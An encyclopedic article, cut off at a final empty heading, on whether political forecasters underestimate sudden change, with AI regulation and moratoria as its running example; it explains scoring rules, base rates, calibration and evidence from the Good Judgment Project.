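# Status quo bias and sudden political change in forecasts of AI policy

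## Forecasting political change and the argument about AI policy

Political forecasting means estimating how likely political events are, such as a government falling, a legislature passing a law, or two states signing a treaty by some date. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured the accuracy of such forecasts by asking people for numerical probabilities and comparing them with what happened. Many of these forecasts now concern artificial intelligence (AI), including whether the United States will regulate AI developers, whether governments will sign a treaty on AI, and whether anyone will impose an AI moratorium, meaning a halt or binding limit on developing or releasing AI systems.

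Such forecasts often give change a low probability, and some people who work on AI policy think that probability is too low. They argue that forecasters have status quo bias, a systematic tendency to underestimate how often change happens, and that politics is prone to sudden changes that these forecasters will miss. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how people make, combine and score forecasts.

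### Forecasting questions

A forecasting question asks about a future event in terms precise enough that people can later agree on the answer. Ordinary political talk is seldom that precise. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, speaking in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, complains that experts use phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Forecasters can also avoid admitting error by leaving the timing vague. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that when an event fails to occur, the forecaster can reply that it almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Requiring forecasters to state a probability and a deadline rules out both replies.

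In 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public platform run by the research organisation RAND, asked about federal AI legislation before 1 January 2026 in its question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes …* Most of the page consists of resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the answer is yes or no. For a yes, both chambers of Congress had to pass a bill, and the president had to sign it or Congress had to override his veto. The bill had to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as mandatory safety standards or a ban on certain uses. Executive orders, new agency rules under existing law, general privacy or cybersecurity laws, research funding, and bills that merely defined AI did not count. The platform's staff would settle any remaining cases by the spirit of the criteria. The crowd's last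 forecast was 1% for yes, and no such law passed.

That 99% for "no" is a status quo forecast, which predicts that the present state of affairs will still hold on the question's closing date. It does not rule out every major change in AI policy. A president could have placed strict controls on AI developers by executive order in December 2025, and the answer would still have been no.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked a similar question about the following year. Its *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order …* does count executive orders. According to the criteria reproduced in Manifold's market of the same title, a single new safety requirement on any private developer or user of AI models is enough, provided the requirement depends on the model's general capability. Some time after late June 2026, the Metaculus forecast stood at 21%, from 820 forecasters.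 The 1% and the 21% are forecasts of different events, so the gap between them doesn't show that expectations of regulation jumped.

### Platforms, markets and tournaments

People on a forecasting platform enter probabilities and revise them as news comes in, and the platform combines them into one figure. Metaculus uses a time-weighted median, according to its *Scores FAQ*. The choice of method matters for unlikely events, because a lone forecaster who expects an upheaval can move a mean much more than a median. Suppose five people give a new AI law probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%. The mean is about 10%, but the median is 3%, and it would stay at 3% even if the fifth person went up to 90%.

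Some researchers "extremize" a group's combined forecast, pushing it away from 50%. They reason that each forecaster is cautious because they have only part of the evidence, while the group as a whole has grounds for more confidence. One method is to multiply the logarithm of the odds by a constant. Doubling the log-odds squares both sides of the odds, so an average of 70% (7 to 3) becomes about 84% (49 to 9), and an average of 10% (1 to 9) becomes about 1.2% (1 to 81). Extremizing can therefore make a group's forecast of no change much more confident than that of its typical member.

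Prediction markets gather opinions through trading. A typical contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 21 cents implies a probability of roughly 21%. A trader who thinks the event is more likely than that has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. Trading on the 2026 US midterm elections came to $2.7 billion on the two major markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026). Manifold works in a similar way with play money.

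In a forecasting tournament, the organisers ask many people the same questions over a fixed period and rank them by accuracy. Because the questions are the same, the organisers can also compare forecasting methods, for instance by training one randomly chosen group and not another.

AI systems can also make these forecasts. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had matched top human forecasters on this benchmark, which takes some of its questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND platform. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He treats conditional questions, such as "if this party wins, will that law pass?", as harder, and AI performance on them as less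 settled.

### Base rates, calibration and scores

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in a stated set of comparable cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress passed a major law on a new technology in 2 of the past 40 years. The base rate is 5% a year. Suppose also that 8 of those 40 years followed a serious accident, and that both laws passed in those 8. The base rate is then 25% for a year after an accident and zero for any other year. The record doesn't determine which set of years a forecaster should use, and much of the disagreement about AI policy is about this choice.

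Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 possible policy changes and about 20 of them happen, she is well calibrated. If 40 happen, her probabilities were too low, and if 8 happen, they were too high. A single forecast can't show whether she is well calibrated, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes occur. Good forecasting also requires discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to the rest. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that a fence-sitter can be perfectly calibrated and yet poor at discrimination. This is true of someone who answers every question with the correct base rate.

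The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average, across questions, of the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The RAND crowd's 1% forecast scored (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001. If Congress had passed the law, the same forecast would have scored (0.01 − 1)² = 0.9801. Answering 50% every time yields 0.25. Some published figures are twice as large because they use the original version of the score, which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" and so runs from 0 to 2. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* gives the formula.

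The squaring has a purpose. If an event's true chance is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, her expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She cannot change the last term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so she gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Metaculus gives the example of a simpler rule that lacks it, which awards points equal to the probability placed on whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who says 5% would average 0.80 points under that rule, while one who says the true 17% would average only 0.72. In political forecasting, the rule would reward people for exaggerating the probability that the status quo continues.

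The logarithmic score is also proper, and it penalizes near-certain forecasts more heavily when they are wrong. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so zero is perfect and every other score is negative. A forecaster who gives 99% to "no" scores −0.01 if she is right and −4.6 if she is wrong. Moving to 99.9% improves her score by 0.009 if she is right and worsens it by 2.3 if she is wrong. Under the Brier score, the same move worsens a wrong forecaster's score by only about 0.018. A platform's choice of rule therefore affects how much a forecaster risks by calling a political change nearly impossible. Metaculus does not accept probabilities below 0.1% on yes-or-no questions.

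A question with a deadline, such as "Will Congress pass this law before 2030?", can resolve yes on any day before the deadline but can resolve no only when the deadline arrives. If a platform scored only the days before resolution, people could gain by forecasting high at first and low later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores over the question's whole scheduled life and counting each day after an early yes as a zero.

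### Two studies of political forecasters

Much of the evidence on how well people forecast politics comes from two projects that Tetlock led. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts over almost twenty years, on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. A question typically offered three outcomes, for example that a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts assigned a probability to each outcome, and they did barely better than chance.

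The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest among five university-based groups. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament ran from 2011 to 2015, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would fall between 10% and 90%, so it covered few very unlikely events. Each year the project moved the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters, a term now used for anyone identified by a top tournament record.

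### The argument about AI policy

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, gives a vivid version of the case against low forecasts. Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia*, recalls that almost none of the older people around her supported gay marriage in 2000, and that many of them later forgot they had ever opposed it. People who forget how fast opinion moved, she argues, expect the present to last. She predicts that pausing AI will "feel impossible until it feels inevitable". Other writers supply other parts of the case. Put together, it runs as follows:

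1. Forecasters give departures from the status quo too little probability.
2. Large political changes come abruptly, so past calm says little about future calm.
3. AI policy is open to such changes.
4. So forecasters should raise their probabilities for rapid AI regulation, AI moratoria and treaties.

Each premise needs its own evidence, and the sections below test them in turn. The first is disputed.

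Status quo bias also comes in more than one form. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, criticises the habit of assuming that nothing ever happens, with the early complacency about Covid-19 as his main example. He grants that continuity is a reasonable default "for most questions on most days", but objects to relying on it for events without a close precedent. Stefan Schubert's essay *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* argues that forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to avert a disaster once they see it coming, as people did with the Y2K computer bug. On that account, the concern is forecasters who expect AI to become dangerous and governments not to respond. A general lean towards the status quo ought to show up in ordinary tournament questions, but a failure to anticipate unprecedented events, or the reaction to a looming danger, might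 not.

The second premise has a long history in the study of policy. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay written for people new to Washington, builds on Friedman's line that "only a crisis" produces real change. A system with many veto points strongly favours doing nothing, so officials who privately agree with a proposal wait for an opening. A crisis creates a policy window, a short period in which a previously blocked proposal can pass. The PATRIOT Act became law the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If most large changes happen this way, ten years without one may mean only that no window opened.

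In support of the third premise, Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that politics, geopolitics and culture increasingly determine how AI will go, and that extending trend lines, which worked well for forecasting AI capabilities, fails in those fields. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* argues that political pressure builds the longer Washington defers serious policymaking. US policy has already changed abruptly once, when President Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, as guests on a Lawfare podcast recount. That change was away from regulation, which complicates the conclusion, since a forecaster who allows for sudden change toward regulation must also allow for sudden change away from it. A further difficulty, which Leicht raises in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, is that a shock might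 produce laws about deepfakes or jobs without regulating the most advanced AI systems, or that the public might learn of AI's part in a disaster only after the chance to act had passed.

The conclusion also depends more on the first premise than it may appear to. Suppose Congress passes five major technology laws in a century. The average is 5% a year whether the laws are evenly spaced or all fall in one turbulent decade, so a forecaster who already says 5% has no reason to go higher merely because change comes in bunches. She would have a reason if forecasters habitually underestimate the rate, or if she sees signs, not yet reflected in the forecasts, that a turbulent decade has begun.

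## What counts as status quo bias in a forecast

The claim that forecasters give change too little probability is a claim about averages, so testing it takes many questions. The tester first codes every question so that "yes" means change. "Will the prime minister still be in office in June?" becomes "Will the prime minister leave office before June?", and a forecast of 90% becomes 10%. The bias is then the mean probability given to change, minus the share of questions on which change came:

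bias = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *xᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* is the probability given to change on question *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the change happened and 0 if it did not. A negative result too large to be explained by chance is status quo bias. A positive result means forecasters expected too much change. If forecasters give change an average probability of 8% over 200 questions and 28 changes (14%) occur, the bias is −6 percentage points.

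Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues did this calculation in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* for forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The participants judged how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and how likely particular borders were to move, within 5, 10 and 25 years. On average, their nuclear forecasts were about 2 points too high and their border forecasts about 2 points too low. Largely the same people therefore leaned towards change on nuclear weapons and towards the status quo on borders.

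Neither gap is large. With 40 border questions, one more or one fewer border change would shift the frequency by 2.5 points. The answer scale also ran in steps of ten points, and participants were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. Someone who saw a 4% chance of change in each of 25 countries would have recorded 0% for every one.

An average can also hide opposite errors. Suppose forecasters say 5% on questions where change happens 10% of the time, and 55% on an equal number where it happens 50% of the time. The mean forecast and the overall frequency of change are both 30%, yet the low forecasts are half what they should be. Forecasts of AI moratoria and treaties tend to be in that low range, so a test should report the error there separately. It should also distinguish consistent bias from random error, as *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) does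 with a statistical model.

### What the definition leaves out

In economics and psychology, "status quo bias" usually means a preference for keeping what one has. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. One question asked students to choose among four investments for inherited money. Some students read that the inheritance was uncommitted, while others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Across the questionnaire, students chose an option more often when it was the existing one. To illustrate the size of the effect, Samuelson and Zeckhauser say that a candidate who would get half the vote in an open contest would get 59% as the incumbent. They found the same tendency in Harvard employees' choice of health plans and in professors'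 pension allocations. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with about 600 Americans, found strong support for the effect in three of the four scenarios it repeated.

The questionnaire gave people the probabilities (the moderate-risk shares had a 50% chance of rising by 30%) and asked what they would choose, so this evidence doesn't measure errors in forecasting. If legislators share this preference for the status quo, new laws will be rarer, and a forecaster who knows this should give new laws a lower probability. Evidence that politicians prefer existing policy therefore doesn't show that low forecasts of change are wrong.

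A high probability of no change may be correct. If 2% of comparable bills become law, a forecaster who gives each one a 2% chance has no bias in the sense used here. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, a guide for beginners, recommends "a conscious status quo bias", meaning a deliberate lean towards continuity.

Slow updating means revising a forecast too little in response to news. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 20% chance of passing. If the majority leader endorses it and its chance rises to 60%, but she moves only to 30%, she underestimates change. If the leader instead disowns it and its chance falls to 2%, but she moves only to 12%, she overestimates change. Over many bills these errors can cancel out. Yuan and colleagues found slow updating in language models in their 2025 study EvolveCast. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes the models' revisions as typically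 too conservative and also inconsistent. A tester can look for slow updating by checking whether upward revisions tend to be followed by more upward revisions. If forecasters took in news fully, the direction of their next revision would be unpredictable.

Some forecasters go wrong on the length of the period. If an event has a probability *f* of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* years is

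*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If *f* is the yearly chance of an event, (1 − *f*)^*T* is the chance that the event does not happen in *T* years. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over 100 years. Adding the yearly figures gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. In their data, people who gave an event a chance of 10% or more over five years mostly gave estimates for longer periods that were too low by this formula. A 10% chance over five years should grow to 19% over ten and 41% over twenty-five. Perhaps these people stayed too close to their first number. They may also have expected a fall in the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. The formula assumes that this rate is constant. If it varies, the forecaster has to multiply together each year's chance of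 no event and subtract the product from 1.

Insensitivity to time can push forecasts in either direction. A forecaster might give an event a 20% chance whatever the deadline, when 20% is right only for five years. The right answer is about 0.4% for one month and 36% for ten years. She would seem to expect too much change if most of the questions had short deadlines, and too little if most had long ones.

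A forecast of no change can be right even when a large change occurs, if the question doesn't cover that change. In January 2026, US special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Quartz reported that Polymarket ruled this was not an invasion, because its contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The raid therefore didn't count against a trader who had put the chance of an invasion at 3%. It did count as a change on another Polymarket contract, which asked whether Maduro would lose power. That contract's price had stayed in the low single digits for weeks and rose only on the evening before the announcement, according to Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened* (2026).

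Tetlock and colleagues recommend a "clairvoyance test" for the wording of forecasting questions, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. The test catches vague questions, but a precise question can pass it and still exclude the form a policy change takes, as RAND's question on AI legislation excluded executive orders.

### Why a list of surprises proves little

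Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to a change that happens, so cases like Maduro's capture don't prove that forecasters underestimate change, though people often cite them as proof. If a forecaster correctly gives 5% to each of 100 independent events, about five should happen, and the chance that none does is only 0.6%. A critic who publishes only those five can make her seem to underestimate change. On the critic's list, the mean forecast is 5% and the frequency of change is 100%, because the list omits the roughly 95 events that she also rated at 5% and that didn't happen. A list of predicted upheavals that didn't happen is equally weak evidence that forecasters expect too much change.

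To interpret the five surprises, we need to know how many forecasts they came from. If she had given each of 100 events a 1% chance, five occurrences would be strong evidence that her probabilities were too low, because at least five would occur only about 0.3% of the time if those probabilities were right. This calculation assumes the events are independent, so if one war caused all five, she made something closer to one mistake than five.

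*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows by simulation that this kind of selection can mislead. The simulation generated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster, who made the best use of the available information, with an "extremist" who added a large constant to each ideal forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35, so judging forecasters only after catastrophes can reward those who always predict catastrophe.

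Forecasters can face severe pressure to warn of disasters. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, though they were later acquitted. As a remedy, *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) proposes grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For example, an evaluator would collect all the events that forecasters rated at about 5% and check what share of them happened.

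### Hard cases for the definition

Coding "yes" as change assumes that we know what the status quo is. Suppose a legislature has passed an AI law that takes effect on 1 August. The rules will change on that date even if nobody does anything more, so it makes sense here to define the status quo as what will happen without a new decision, and count delay or repeal as change. If 30% of such laws are delayed and a forecaster gives delay only a 10% chance, she has status quo bias, even though she is predicting that new rules will arrive on time.

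Steady trends are harder to classify, because "no change" and "same trend" are different forecasts. For example, forecasters might answer 100 questions about whether some rising number, such as the count of countries with an AI law, will be higher in a year. They say 70% on average, and the number rises in 90 cases. If the status quo is today's level, they gave change a 70% chance when it happened 90% of the time, which is a status quo bias of 20 points. If the status quo is the trend, they gave a break in the trend a 30% chance when breaks happened 10% of the time, so they overestimated change by 20 points. A tester has to pick one coding before seeing the results, or report both. The trend is often the tougher standard. Zucker notes that the experts in Tetlock's early research did worse than simple models that extended recent trends.

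Suppose a president who often reverses policy has a 30% chance each month of switching an export ban on or off. The chance of at least one switch in three months is 66% (1 − 0.7³). The chance that the policy on the last day differs from today's is only 47%, because a second switch undoes the first. A question about whether the policy will change before a deadline therefore needs a different forecast from one about what the policy will be on the deadline. A 40% forecast of change would be too low for either question.

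### The "nothing ever happens" dispute

Some traders and commentators use the slogan "nothing ever happens" to argue for continuity. Blockworks' *Why investors should say ‘no’ more often* explains that nobody means it literally. The idea is that people expect extraordinary events far more often than they occur, and that real upheavals tend to matter less than people expect. Its main example is the "Liberation Day" tariffs, which proved less consequential for long-term investors than they had feared. The example is an awkward fit for policy forecasting, because the tariffs were themselves a large change of policy, even though share prices stayed at about the same level.

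Defenders of the slogan can also point to Polymarket's own count, in which 73.3% of resolved markets ended in "no". In April 2026 the artist Sterling Crispin released a trading bot that buys only "no", and it has been losing money, according to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*. Buying "no" isn't profitable if prices already reflect how often it wins. A buyer who pays 75 cents for a contract that returns a dollar 73.3% of the time loses 1.7 cents on average. Crispin set the bot to pay at most 65 cents, but "no" is usually that cheap only when other traders see a better than usual chance of "yes".

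A "no" result does not always mean that nothing happened. Polymarket often lists a separate contract for each candidate in an election, so a race with ten candidates yields nine "no" results and one "yes", even when the incumbent loses. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found an average of about four traded contracts per political event and a maximum of 70.

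Polymarket sells baskets under the slogan's name, which pay out if none of several unlikely events occurs. Two of them, one about Jerome Powell and one about US military strikes, have already lost because a listed event occurred. Traders priced "Nothing" at 56% in the basket for 2026. Probabilities compound across events much as they do across years. With ten independent events at 5% each, the chance that at least one happens is 40%. A forecaster can therefore consistently think each upheaval on a list is unlikely and still expect to see one of them.

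A forecaster who always gave change a 0% chance would have a Brier score equal to the frequency of change. Tetlock and colleagues used this rule as a benchmark. For new nuclear powers within five years, it scored 0.02, slightly better than the participants' 0.03. For border changes within 25 years, it scored 0.23, much worse than the participants' 0.15. The rule is hard to improve on over short periods in which almost nothing happens, but it gets steadily worse as the period lengthens and changes accumulate.

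Zucker's objection concerns incentives as well as the lack of precedent for events like Covid-19. Someone who warns of a 10% risk will usually look wrong and lose credibility, while everyone shares the harm from a disaster that nobody warned about. He cites the journalist Kelsey Piper, who told her family in early February 2020 to plan for quarantine but was more guarded in print. In such cases, published forecasts can show status quo bias even if private beliefs do not.

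Forecasting platforms may instead give forecasters an incentive to overstate the chance of sudden change. A question about whether a war will start, for example, can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline, so an impatient forecaster gains by exaggerating the chance of "yes". Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, give this explanation for a pattern on Metaculus, where forecasters gave unscheduled events an average probability of 37% and 25.8% of them happened.

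Another problem is that forecasters can agree without having independent reasons. If five people each say 2% because they all rely on the slogan, their agreement adds no evidence, but extremizing by doubling the log-odds would still turn their 2% into 0.04%.

Both sides can accept a low starting probability for most upheavals. They disagree about how far to move from it when an event has no close precedent. The share of all markets that end in "no" has little bearing on that question.

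### The data a fair test needs

To test whether forecasters underestimate political change, a researcher needs a complete set of questions written before anyone knew the outcomes, with the answer that counts as "change" decided in advance for each. The choice of questions largely determines the base rate of change. Tetlock and colleagues point out that adding countries like Iceland and Fiji to a list of potential nuclear powers would lower the base rate. They suggest letting people on opposite sides of a dispute take turns nominating questions they expect the other side to get wrong.

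The set of scored questions should include only those whose closing date has passed. Suppose forecasters correctly give a 20% chance to each of 100 questions on whether some law will pass before 2030. By the end of 2026, perhaps eight have resolved "yes" and, barring unusual events, none can have resolved "no". An analyst who scored only the resolved questions would find that all of these 20% forecasts came true. Hoga and Lehmann call this a "surprisingly early" bias and avoid it by leaving out every question that could still have been open when they collected their data. The problem is acute for AI policy because many of the questions people care about have distant deadlines.

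Linked questions need to be grouped, so that one upheaval doesn't count twenty times. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket purchases at under 10 cents lost 6.3% on average with every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% with contracts grouped by event and every event counted equally. Neither figure measures status quo bias, because a cheap contract can be a bet on continuity as well as on change.

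The researcher also has to compare forecasts made a stated length of time before the deadline. A forecast of 95% on the morning of a vote is little evidence of whether anyone expected the law a year earlier. The researcher should also split the results by topic and by length of period, because the nuclear and border forecasts of 1988 and 1997 would have looked almost unbiased if pooled.

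## Do tournament forecasters underestimate change?

On ordinary political questions, most tournament forecasters have given change too much probability. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose questions Satopää and colleagues recoded so that "yes" always meant a departure from the status quo. The status quo changed in about 19% of the questions. A month before the outcome, untrained people working alone gave change roughly twice that probability on average, while superforecasters were close to the actual rate. The record is more mixed for forecasts that look decades ahead, and on AI forecasters underestimated progress.

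### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues separate the reasons forecasts miss into too little information, bias and noise, which a coin game can illustrate. Forecasters must give the probability that a fair coin will land heads on both of two tosses. With no other information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. Her forecasts vary with the outcome because she has information. A second forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. She says 36% before any toss, and over many rounds her forecasts are too high, which is bias. A third forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. He also says 50% or 0%, but his forecasts vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which is noise.

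For political questions, the model works as follows:

1. All the evidence for and against a change, including evidence that nobody has yet, adds up to a total *Z*\*. The change happens if *Z*\* is above zero. Across questions, *Z*\* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of *μ*\*. The base rate of change is therefore Φ(*μ*\*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A base rate of 19% corresponds to a *μ*\* of about −0.88.
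2. The forecaster forms an impression of that total, *Z*. Her impressions average *μ*\* + *μ*. The term *μ* is her bias, and it is positive if she leans towards change.
3. Her information, *γ*, is the covariance between *Z* and *Z*\*. It is 0 for someone who knows nothing relevant and 1 for someone who knows everything.
4. Her noise, *δ*, is whatever variance in *Z* is left over.
5. She doesn't know about her bias or her noise, so she takes her impression at face value and states the probability Φ(*Z*/√(1 − *γ*)).

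Bias in this model is a distance along the bell curve, so a bias of +0.46 does not mean 46 percentage points. To compare it with the definition of status quo bias used so far (mean forecast minus frequency of change), we need the mean forecast that the model implies. Satopää and colleagues don't give a formula for this, but one follows from theirs. The stated probability is the chance that *Z* exceeds √(1 − *γ*) times a random draw from a standard bell curve. The difference between those two quantities has a mean of *μ*\* + *μ* and a variance of (*γ* + *δ*) + (1 − *γ*), which is 1 + *δ*. So

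mean forecast = Φ((*μ*\* + *μ*)/√(1 + *δ*))

Noise, unlike information, still affects the mean forecast. It pulls the mean towards 50% even when bias is zero, which raises it for a rare event. Suppose the evidence justifies a forecast of 10%, but a forecaster misreads it by 0.7 on the probit (bell-curve) scale, equally often in each direction. Her forecasts are then 28% and 2.4%, which average 15% because a forecast of 10% can rise much further than it can fall.

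The effect can be large. Satopää and colleagues first tested their method on simulated forecasts, with values chosen to resemble untrained individuals: a base rate of 21%, a bias of 0.50 and noise of 1.00. Putting those values into the formula above (a calculation made here, not in their paper) gives a mean forecast of 28% with noise alone, 38% with bias alone and 41% with both, nearly double the true frequency. Someone who reacts to news that turns out not to matter can therefore overestimate rare changes on average, even without believing that the world is about to change.

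### What the recoded questions showed

The analysis covered yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days. One asked whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011, a deadline it missed by two months. The project randomly assigned some people to a probability tutorial, which advised them, among other things, to look for comparable past cases, and put some of them into teams. Superforecasters were selected for their past performance. Satopää and colleagues compared these groups two at a time, on questions that both had answered, using each person's latest forecast as of 30 days before the question resolved.

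| Group | Questions | Bias (95% interval) | Noise | Frequency of change | Implied mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 191 | +0.46 (0.29 to 0.65) | 0.91 | 19% | 38% |
| Trained individuals | 191 | +0.45 (0.28 to 0.63) | 0.70 | 19% | 37% |
| Trained teams | 191 | +0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.54 | 19% | 32% |
| Untrained individuals | 140 | +0.36 (0.14 to 0.60) | 1.02 | 20% | 37% |
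| Trained teams | 140 | +0.22 (0.00 to 0.45) | 0.65 | 20% | 31% |
| Superforecasters | 140 | −0.09 (−0.30 to 0.12) | 0.28 | 20% | 21% |

The last column comes from the formula above, and the frequencies are the model's estimates. Groups are comparable only on the same set of questions, so the superforecasters' −0.09 should be compared with the +0.36 for untrained individuals, not the +0.46.

Ordinary forecasters clearly tended to overestimate the chance of change. The tutorial told people to consult base rates, but it hardly affected this bias and improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Working in a team did reduce the bias. Satopää and colleagues suspect that bias is harder to reduce because forecasters have to work out a base rate for each new subject, while they can reduce noise just by avoiding extreme answers. Noise also harmed accuracy more. They estimate that removing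 it would have cut the untrained individuals' Brier score by about half, and removing bias by about a third.

The superforecasters' bias is slightly negative, in the direction of status quo bias, but the interval includes zero and their remaining noise raises their forecasts. The implied mean forecast is 21% for changes that happened 20% of the time. It would be about 16% if their true bias were at the bottom of the interval, and about 26% if it were at the top. The data therefore can't exclude a modest lean in either direction. They do exclude an error anywhere near as large as the untrained forecasters', and they exclude the possibility that the best forecasters routinely gave change half the probability they should have.

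If a question closes as soon as the change happens, measuring forecasts 30 days before the close makes a forecaster look more attached to the status quo than she is. Imagine 100 questions that are open for 120 days, each with a steady daily risk that adds up to a 20% chance of change. A perfect forecaster starts at 20% and comes down to about 5% with 30 days left if nothing has happened. On the 80 questions where nothing changes, her measured forecast is 5%. On the 15 or so where change comes after the first month, it averages about 13%. Her mean forecast is then about 7%, although change came on 15% of the questions that the test could use. Not all real questions work like this, since some events have fixed dates. Where the problem does arise, it makes the ordinary forecasters' lean towards change more striking, and it may partly explain the superforecasters' small negative figure.

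These questions provide only limited evidence about AI policy. The tournament's sponsor chose varied topics, from the Syrian civil war to Arctic sea ice to the gap between German and Spanish bond yields, and the estimates combine them all. Forecasters might err in one direction on new laws and in the other on bond yields. The organisers also avoided events that looked nearly impossible, so a typical question was about a change that somebody already thought might be coming. Forecasters could overestimate changes that are in the news and still overlook others.

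### The last days of a question

The lean towards change shifted as resolution approached. Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before resolution. Superforecasters and regular trained teams both started with average forecasts above the base rate. In roughly the last ten days, the superforecasters' average fell below it, while the regular teams' average stayed above. During those days the tournament's best forecasters did underestimate change, and they were more biased than the regular teams.

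The researchers suspect that superforecasters were trying to win the tournament. Someone who believes that an event has a 5% chance can say 0.5% instead. If nothing happens, her Brier penalty for that day falls from 0.0025 to 0.000025. The gain is tiny, but she gets it on nearly every such question, and in a close contest it might put her in first place. If the event does happen, she may drop far down the table, but a competitor who cares only about coming first may accept that risk. Honest forecasts get the best Brier scores on average, but a prize for first place can still give people a reason to gamble on the status quo. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is a guess. If it is right, we should be wary of near-zero forecasts made shortly before a deadline by people competing for a ranking, but it gives no reason to distrust a forecast made a year ahead.

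### From individuals to crowds

People who argue about AI policy usually quote a crowd's forecast rather than an individual's, and the method of combining forecasts affects the crowd's bias. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the same model to the same tournament in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. Simply averaging untrained individuals' probabilities improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Lower noise improved the score by 0.07, while higher bias and lost information worsened it by 0.02.

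Averaging probabilities adds bias because errors on a rare event don't cancel out. The forecasts of 28% and 2.4% in the earlier example average 15%, although both came from evidence that justified 10%. If we convert each forecast to its position on the bell curve, average the positions and convert back, we get 10%. In the tournament data, this method removed noise and left the individuals' bias roughly unchanged. Taking the median, or dropping the most extreme forecasts before averaging, also avoided most of the added bias.

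Some methods went further and reduced individual forecasters' bias. One was extremizing, which pushes the combined forecast for a rare change down towards zero. This helped because the individual forecasts were too high. Prediction markets did best among the methods that didn't need a record of forecasters' past accuracy. The project ran two markets in its second year, and they reduced bias and noise and drew more information from traders. For an unlikely change, a market price or an extremized forecast is therefore likely to be lower than a typical participant's forecast, and in this tournament the lower figure was more accurate. But if a crowd is already biased towards the status quo, extremizing would make its error worse.

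### Scheduled and unscheduled events on Metaculus

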